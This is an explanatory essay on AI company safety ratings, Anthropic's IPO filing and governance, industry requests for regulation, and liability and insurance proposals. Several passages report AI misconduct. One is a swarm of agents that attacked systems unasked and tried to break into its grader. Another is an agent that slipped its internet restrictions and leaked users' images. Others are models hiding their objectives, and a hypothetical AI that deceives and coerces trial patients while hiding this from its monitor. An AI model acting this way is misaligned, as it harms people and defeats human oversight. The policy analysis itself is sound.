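The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then used it to grade eight companies in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems at least as capable as people.

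SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only how companies manage risk. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. In both ratings, Anthropic and OpenAI score higher than the others, and no company scores well.

Both ratings depend mainly on what companies publish. A company that publishes detailed reports about its dangerous models can outscore one that has less dangerous models but publishes nothing. The ratings are reasonable evidence of whether a company has a plan and tells people about it. They don't show how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, which no outside panel knows how to measure.

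A good relative score can also mislead. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, joined a public statement attacking Anthropic, the company at the top of both tables. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) objects that Anthropic warns about AI systems that improve themselves while racing to build one first. That criticism could be true even if Anthropic is the most careful company in the race.

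### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had applied to sell shares to the public a few weeks earlier. A US company that does this must file a registration statement, called a Form S-1, and can be sued if the document is misleading. Companies therefore list as many risks as they can, and a warning in an S-1 doesn't prove that managers are seriously worried about that risk.

Some of Anthropic's warnings are unusual, however. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research. The models have also become better at hiding their objectives. Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result, which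 would make alignment harder to sell even if customers wanted it.

Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. This is the problem of the firm that cannot pay, and it applies to Anthropic even though the company is far richer than the $10 billion one in the earlier example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's funds at $131 billion before the share sale. That could pay for a very large accident, but would cover only about an eighth of a $1 trillion one.

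Anthropic also describes caution as a cost in the filing, warning that its positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it played down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also notes its claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up the development of better AI. A company that believes this will find it very expensive to slow down alone.

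Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing mentions harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering AI's harms to everyone else. His complaint is fair, but it is about the law, which requires an S-1 to inform investors. Alphabet took the same approach in its annual report for 2018, warning that ethical problems with AI could damage its brands and revenue. Readers can therefore use such filings to learn which harms a company expects could cost it money, but will learn little about how much harm it does.

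### Who can put the mission first

An S-1 is much stronger evidence about control, because it sets out rules that bind the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and against a stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI has had the same legal form since October 2025.

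Public benefit corporation status protects directors who give up profit. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis explains that Musk offered so much that the directors of an ordinary company could hardly refuse, whatever they thought he would do with Twitter. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations, but they don't have to give them any particular weight. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for getting the balance wrong, not the people the company's stated purpose is meant to benefit.

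Anthropic has added two unusual features to its governance. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

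The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their financial stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Going by Lichtenberg's figures, the company has about 17 billion shares in all, so the seven together own roughly 10% of it. They have promised to give away 80% of that, which would leave them with about 2%. Because of their votes, outside investors could not stop them from sacrificing profit for safety, or from choosing speed instead. If they did sacrifice profit, most of the money lost would be other people's.

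The trust is supposed to check the founders, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. He also describes the trust as a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Its four current members are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

OpenAI's non-profit board was legally responsible for the company's mission and had the power to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, but could not use that power without losing most of the staff. When the board dismissed him in November 2023, nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The employees may have thought the board was wrong, and it had explained itself badly. But many also owned stakes in the company and were about to sell some in a deal that valued it at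 around $86 billion.

When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a further protection that requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. This is stricter than the balancing required of Anthropic's directors, and because public officials negotiated it, the company can't quietly drop it. However, the directors still decide what counts as a question of safety.

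Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The listed examples, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are too small and too different to be used to predict the result. The warnings and the voting rules did not deter investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November IPO, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

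## Why AI companies ask for regulation

In the autumn of 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, its chief executive asked governments to make AI companies slow down. OpenAI made similar requests. Critics saw the requests as regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the industry instead of the public. Judging that charge requires knowing what each request would oblige the companies to do, and most would oblige them to do nothing until a law passes or an agreement is signed.

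### What Amodei promised and what he asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had become much better at helping to build the next generation of AI, and he feared that this progress could outpace people's ability to control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems without being asked to and tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

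Anthropic committed to one of his three steps, embedded evaluators. Outsiders, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, get the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic can't take the other two steps alone, because they require AI companies in democracies to agree on common standards and limits to the speed of progress, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

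Amodei also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks today's models are good enough to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and a wider power to pace development. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. It had also delayed the main training run of its next frontier model by six weeks, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch. The delay was a real sacrifice in such a fast market, but Anthropic chose its length, and nobody outside the company could have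 enforced it.

### OpenAI's requests

OpenAI set out its position three days before Amodei's first essay. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, security and incident reports. The rules would apply only to the "handful" of laboratories that build the most capable systems. He also promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards, which he said would supplement the law rather than replace it.

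On 21 September OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, in which it asked the United States to lead work on global technical standards. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) reports that the company wanted Washington to use the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that already tests some models. In July, Sam Altman had suggested an international forum, partly to guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The forum would make AI technology available to countries and companies that followed its rules, so joining would bring a commercial reward.

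Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted AI labs to agree on such limits and to have safeguards ready before each step up. The limits would loosen as confidence in safety grew, but Altman and Brockman didn't explain how anyone would enforce them.

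They also had trouble saying what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses much of what models gain by reasoning at length. As 凤凰网 points out, OpenAI's figures came from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them or tell whether the company is keeping to a limit based on them.

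OpenAI could also point to a sacrifice. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause came after several security incidents. In one, an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and leaked users' images. Anthropic's delay did not follow an accident, so it is somewhat better evidence of caution.

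### The joint standards body and the antitrust waiver

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun discussing a shared standards body before Amodei's first essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that on 15 September OpenAI confirmed the work. The companies hope to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

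*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight. They decided to go ahead without it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

Their model is FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to belong to FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves most of its rules, and FINRA can fine members or bar them from the business. The new authority would have no legal powers, so an AI company that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models. The nuclear industry's institute also lacked legal powers, but it could report a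 bad plant to a regulator that had them.

The authority could probably do all of this without special permission, since competitors often write technical standards together. But an agreement on speed, such as one between Anthropic and OpenAI not to release a stronger model before June, would limit what the companies sell, which US antitrust law normally forbids. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, which is why he wants a narrow antitrust waiver.

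Such an agreement can look just like a cartel. In the earlier example of two firms deciding when to release, both earned more by agreeing to wait. Firms that delayed only to keep selling old models at high prices would also earn more, so an official couldn't tell the two kinds of agreement apart by the extra profit. The official would have to check whether the companies use the delay for testing, whether they also discuss prices, and whether a newcomer can enter on the same terms.

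### The leaked bill and the Paris Call

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws.

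Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a post reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that lawmakers had asked to see the company's proposals in legal language, and that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted. It left out pacing, for example, because the company was still working out how to write that into law.

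Cimino defended the use of courts, saying a government could abuse the power to halt a model. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that officials never use the power when they need it. The bill took its threshold for catastrophic risk from California law, which sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. He said it was probably time to reconsider that threshold too.

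The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security commits its signatories to less. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A signatory can therefore skip a test it considers inappropriate without breaking its promise. The Call also doesn't provide for governments to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans, which Anthropic had argued was necessary after an earlier summit in Paris.

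### The case that the companies mean it

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that several cynical theories are clearly false: that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get everyone else banned.

Some of the people who warn about AI have no product to sell. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster from AI at 10% or more. Others risked or gave up money because of their concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was gambling with people's lives.

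Alexander also shows that Amodei held these views before he had a company. In 2013, when he didn't work in technology, he took part in a long recorded debate about the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an AI arms race and hoped to get the competing organisations to cooperate.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the companies invented the danger. It is weaker evidence that they have asked for the right rules, because a person can sincerely fear a disaster and still prefer the precaution that suits his company. It also supports Amodei more than his competitors. Alexander cites Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley recalls proposing a coalition of AI labs to avoid an arms race, and Brockman repeatedly asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. Brockman has now signed a proposal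 for shared limits. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but he can't claim to have believed in the idea all along.

### The case that they are protecting their position

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his commercial ambitions come first. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing its share sale, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf says the company supports only rules that give it an advantage, such as requiring everyone to run tests it already runs, and will revise its own proposals when they get in its way.

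Karpf's most specific objection is to the embedded evaluators. Banks have supervisors in their offices because the government puts them there. Anthropic's evaluators have no such backing, and they will work beside people who earn far more. If an evaluator earns a fifth as much as Anthropic employees with the same skills, Karpf expects that person to apply for a job there sooner or later. If the industry's funders pay evaluators a matching salary instead, the evaluators are no longer independent.

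Other industries have partly solved this problem. The nuclear institute matches industry pay, and a common fund paid the more honest auditors in Gujarat. Anthropic could copy both arrangements, but it could still end the evaluators' access at any time, which is Karpf's strongest point.

He goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already reported the opposite. Amodei's November essay warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

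In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) criticise the antitrust exemption as "a ruse". But they don't oppose safety talks between companies, and they propose a way to organise them until Washington has better leadership.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracts from harms that already exist, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to that company's pause in training.

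### A real wish for rules, and for convenient ones

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic cares about the danger and has made some choices that hurt it, but that the draft bill put the company's business interests first.

Mowshowitz objects most to the rule for blocking models, which Cimino had compared with emergency orders against dangerous workplaces. He replies that workplace accidents are an ordinary danger, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should stop the model first and argue in court afterwards. He adds that the officials who had to prove an imminent catastrophe would probably have only one source of information inside the company, an evaluator the company had chosen.

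Anthropic had a good reason to want a judge involved, because in June the government had forced it to withdraw its newest model, Fable 5, with hardly any formal procedure. Mowshowitz thinks the government handled that badly. He would prefer that it have clear power to block a model immediately and that the company be able to challenge the block quickly in court. That would protect companies from arbitrary government decisions without leaving a dangerous model in use while the dispute is settled.

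The disagreement became more personal when the safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed conduct by Anthropic that seemed inconsistent with its warnings, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, the end of its promise to pause unilaterally, and the draft bill. Amodei replied with a list, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), of choices that had cost the company money. He said Anthropic had supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular, built strong safeguards against biological weapons, delayed a model called Mythos, and refused to sell to companies based in China. He admitted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes.

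Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. Amodei defends most of the rest with his theory of a "race to the top", in which a company that shows safety is possible pushes others to follow, especially if it is in the lead. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Amodei admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. His theory could justify almost any investment in speed, so it would be more convincing if he said what evidence would make him give it up.

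### Four checks on each request

We can't observe a company's motives for requesting regulation, but we can check whether the rules would cost it more than they would cost its rivals, whether its leaders supported regulation before that was profitable, whether they accept enforcement against themselves, and whether the rules would displace a stricter law.

| Request | Cost compared with rivals | Held before it was profitable | Enforcement against the company | Displaces stricter law |
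|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Higher now, lower if a law makes rivals catch up | Yes, in general terms | None, since Anthropic can end their access | No |
| OpenAI's national rules | Similar for all leading labs | No, its position has changed | Yes, if Congress acts | Yes, state laws on the same risks |
| Joint standards body | Depends on who has to join | Amodei wanted cooperation by 2017 | No powers announced | No, unless Congress accepts it in place of a law |
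| Antitrust waiver | May protect the leaders | As above | None in itself | Relaxes antitrust law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Similar for all leading labs | Partly | Yes, but with a high bar | Yes, some state laws |
| Paris Call | Almost none | Nothing costly to believe | None | No |

By Kennard's reasoning, a company that already follows a practice gains when the law requires it, even if complying costs its rivals little, because its own costs don't rise. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators first could therefore be sincere, strategic or both. Twenty evaluators at $500,000 each would cost only $10 million a year, or about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, though a report that delayed a release could cost much more.

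The same team would cost a company with $50 million in revenue a fifth of that revenue, so rules that covered everyone would burden small companies more. But Lehane wants start-ups exempt, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies. This counts against the most popular version of the capture theory, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation in order to drive out small competitors. An agreement limiting how fast the leading companies develop AI could still protect whichever of them is ahead, but companies outside the agreement would have more time to catch up.

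OpenAI has the least consistent record. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license powerful AI models. OpenAI opposed California's first big AI safety bill in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. It now wants mandatory rules again. Like GM on fuel economy, OpenAI has tended to change its position with the politics, most recently when Congress looked more likely to act. But AI also became more dangerous over those years, and Lehane says the recent jump in capabilities is why OpenAI now supports some bills it did not endorse before.

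Anthropic has been steadier, though not always in favour of strict enforcement. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to weaken the part of the same bill that would have let the state act before any harm occurred. After the legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Whether a company wants federal law to displace state law is probably the most revealing check, since a weak national rule that cancels strong state ones can leave the company with fewer obligations than before. In a 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. *OpenAI public policy agenda* (2026) supports overriding state laws on frontier safety risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. In July, Lehane (2026) told states in *The US is advancing AI safety through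 state and federal action* to avoid "mission creep" and leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Two months later he endorsed four more California bills, including one to approve independent organisations that assess AI risks. So OpenAI has moved towards stricter state law while it waits for Congress, but it still wants Congress to override that law.

Anthropic says Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong national standard. Mowshowitz thinks the leaked bill did not meet that condition and was not clearly better than passing no bill. Cimino has promised to rewrite this part so that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

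### The companies and funds on the other side

Many people with money in AI want fewer rules. Jensen Huang of Nvidia says none are needed. President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and his adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money rather than the company's. The network wants a single national AI policy instead of many state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. OpenAI now lists the act among the laws it supports, though Brockman has helped pay for a campaign against the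 legislator who sponsored it.

Meta set up its own funds to support state candidates friendly to AI, but Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI rules.

Meta and Nvidia could easily afford to comply with safety rules but oppose them anyway, which is hard to explain if such rules simply benefit large companies. Their opposition is easier to explain if companies expect the rules to affect them differently, as power companies with nuclear plants and those with coal plants did. The opponents' motives are at least as commercial as Anthropic's but attract less suspicion, perhaps because people already expect them to be commercial.

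### Why a good motive is not enough

DuPont stood to profit from the end of CFCs, but the world still needed to stop making them. A sincere company can also ask for a bad rule. Suppose a company that wants to hurt its rivals proposes a law that would prevent $5 billion of expected harm at a cost of $1 billion. Another company, which sincerely fears AI, proposes a law that would prevent $1 billion of harm but cancel state laws that would have prevented $2 billion. The public should prefer the first law.

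Motive still matters where outsiders can't check the details. Officials can read a bill's definition of a catastrophe, but they depend on the companies to tell them whether a test would catch a dangerous model or how long a safe delay needs to be. A company with a commercial reason to prefer one answer may give that answer in good faith. Motive also affects how long support lasts. Power companies that backed a carbon market because they feared something worse often stopped supporting it when the threat passed, and the current threat to AI companies comes partly from a Congress that changes hands in January.

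A law reduces both problems because it still binds a company that changes its mind, and it can require the company to show its evidence to people the company did not choose. By that standard, the five elements in Amodei's November essay are worth more than Anthropic's voluntary steps, even if Anthropic is sincere about every one of them.

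## Proposals for making AI safety pay

A law can require an AI company to take a precaution, or it can give the company a financial reason to take it. Lawyers, economists and engineers have suggested many ways to create such a reason, and the table describes five of them.

| Proposal | Who pays whom | When | What somebody has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger liability | The developer pays victims | After an accident | That the model caused the harm, and perhaps how much worse it could have been |
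| Compulsory insurance | The developer pays an insurer, which pays victims | Every year, starting before any accident | How likely a disaster is |
| Better measurement | Governments, donors or developers pay for tests, and careless developers lose business | Before and after release | How a model behaves |
| Computing permits | The developer pays the government or another developer | Before training | How much computing power the training uses |
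| Purchasing rules and private regulators | Governments pay only suppliers that meet a standard, and developers pay a licensed inspector | Before a sale or release | Whether the developer meets the standard |

The evidence for these proposals is mostly argument and analogy. Governments have hardly tried any of them on the most capable AI models, so nobody can compare companies that faced them with companies that did not.

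### Charging for near misses

Ordinary liability is weakest for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more than it has. To address this, Weil (2024) suggests in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that a developer should pay extra after a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and it hides this from the staff and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug then does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people, so the developer would normally owe $10 million. If the court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion. Weil would have the developer pay that amount too, which comes to another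 $20 million for each victim.

US law makes such awards difficult. Courts normally award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, only in cases of malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and Weil's is 200 times. A state could drop the malice requirement by statute, but it could not overrule the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution.

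A jury would also have to decide whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2% or 0.02%, and the lower figure would cut the extra payment to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. His reply is reasonable, but two juries could still award very different amounts for the same conduct.

Another weakness is that the sum gives the developer the right incentive only if a dangerous system reliably causes a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If that happens only one time in ten, the developer faces expected damages of $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil accepts that his scheme fails if catastrophes are likely to come without warning.

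Companies might also prevent the small harms that lead to damages without reducing the large risk. For example, a developer could train its model not to deceive patients without making it any less willing to deceive people when more is at stake. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, which supports near-miss damages, concedes this point. It proposes setting the damages according to how far preventing the small harm also reduces the large risk, but the court would then have to estimate another uncertain quantity.

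In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil lists problems that lawsuits can't solve. Safety research benefits competitors who did not pay for it, so companies do too little of it even if they pay for all the harm they cause. A developer that publishes its methods may lead its rivals to rush, but no court would hold it responsible for their accidents. Developers could also move to a country with weaker laws. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies for safety research, and treaties under which countries enforce each other's court judgments. Full liability also makes a company too cautious when others share the benefits of its product, and he suggests subsidies for this problem too.

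Dean Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that most lawsuits end in dismissal or a settlement, so courts seldom establish what happened or set a precedent. He adds that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all.

Legislators have mostly pursued ordinary liability. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that treat software, including AI, as a product. Its maker will have to compensate people injured by a defect, even if they can't prove the maker was careless. New Jersey is considering a similar bill for chatbots. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that providers could be liable to injured users even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill has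 been in its current committee since October.

A bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A Senate draft bill would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

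Under the CLAIM Act, a proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, third parties could sue AI developers more easily (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It is draft legislation (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). It addresses a larger gap than New Jersey's bill, because pressure from customers does little to protect third parties.

Near-miss damages are still a proposal. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in February at which Weil would present them and an insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities.

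### Compulsory insurance

If a developer has to carry insurance, it starts paying for a possible disaster before one happens. It can't release a model unless an insurer agrees to cover the model or investors put up enough money to take the place of insurance. Weil likes this because it gives a more cautious party a say in whether the model is released.

But insurance can make a company careless because somebody else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published in December 2025, examines when insurers do enough good through inspections, conditions and discounts to outweigh moral hazard. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

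Trout thinks insurers could improve safety most where companies' own incentives are worst, which in frontier AI means catastrophes that hurt outsiders. He doesn't consider companies' limited assets the main problem. The largest insurance packages for a single company come to no more than about $20 billion, which Microsoft or Alphabet could pay themselves. In 2025 he was less sure that Anthropic could, but it now has $131 billion in funds, which is more than enough. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times.

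He puts more weight on competition for customers, on research that rivals can copy, and on overconfidence. The company most willing to build a powerful system quickly is probably also the one that most underestimates the danger. If the economy depends on the company, it may also expect the government to rescue it after a disaster.

This reasoning is sound for a $20 billion accident, but Trout chose that figure because insurers can't cover much more. Insurance therefore leaves much of the original gap open for the very worst accidents.

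His survey of other industries suggests when insurers try hard to prevent losses. They pay more attention to a few large customers than to thousands of small ones, and people in the business told him that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of that attention. They are also better at preventing harm that appears soon. They failed to prevent harm from asbestos because the claims arrived decades later, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed. Insurers that specialise in one industry do well, especially mutuals, which their customers own, like the one that covers damage to US nuclear plants. Competition between insurers can discourage prevention, since an insurer that pays for safety research may lose its newly safer customers to a cheaper rival.

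Clear and strict liability also helps, because without it an insurer may find it cheaper to help its customers avoid blame than avoid accidents. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who buried damaging findings about security breaches, and some insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have mostly taught those employers how to avoid lawsuits.

Insurance seems to have reduced large pollution accidents, such as leaks from fuel tanks, but in some cases it made frequent, minor pollution worse. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers buy bonds, which work much like insurance, to cover damage the producers might leave behind. Many of the riskiest small producers left the business, and the industry's environmental record improved.

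Trout therefore cares a great deal about how a government writes the requirement.

| | Requirement he expects to achieve little | Requirement he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What the policy covers | Mostly small, frequent harms | Specific catastrophes, which the insurer may not exclude |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
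| Can a company use an insurer it owns? | Yes | No |

Nobody would currently sell the policy in the right-hand column. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the amount covered, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects no offers above about $500 million. He proposes that the government encourage AI companies to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool with higher premiums if the companies don't.

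The US government did something similar for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act requires plant owners to carry insurance and limits their liability, and it led insurers to form a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. Weil and Trout disagree about whether to limit AI developers' liability too, and neither has data that would settle the question. Weil wants developers to bear the whole risk. He thinks the Act is a bad model for AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI system. Trout would accept a high limit, arguing that beyond a certain point more liability hardly changes how careful anyone is.

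The pool's record is mixed, since it was already insuring plant owners when Three Mile Island melted down. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better, because the owners formed theirs after the accident. But the accident may have frightened the owners into taking more care, and the type of insurer may have mattered much less.

Weil supports both near-miss damages and compulsory insurance, but the two are hard to combine. California, where several leading AI companies are based, doesn't let insurers cover punitive damages. If legislators changed that, insurers would face large, unpredictable awards of the kind that drove them out of the market in the 1980s.

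Some insurers already sell policies for AI errors. *Acting with AI* (2026) mentions new products from Munich Re, and warns that insurance invites carelessness unless the law ties liability to what a company did to keep its system under control. Governments require insurance for some uses of AI. California, for example, makes companies that test driverless cars show they can pay $5 million in damages. But no government appears to require frontier developers to insure against a catastrophe. Existing policies normally exclude war, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure.

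### Can insurers price a disaster that has never happened?

Nuclear power is the most encouraging example. Trout cites a 1981 study that used premiums to estimate that insurers were charging as if a reactor core would be damaged once in 400 years of operation. A report for the US government had put the figure at once in 20,000 years. In 1992, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed actual events, and the insurers' figure turned out to be closer.

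This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the government's report dates from 1975, while the premiums in the 1981 study may already have reflected the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Insurers also charge more when they are unsure, so a high premium can reflect caution and the pursuit of profit as well as a good estimate of the risk. But if the aim is to make a developer careful, a premium that is somewhat too high does less damage than one that is 50 times too low.

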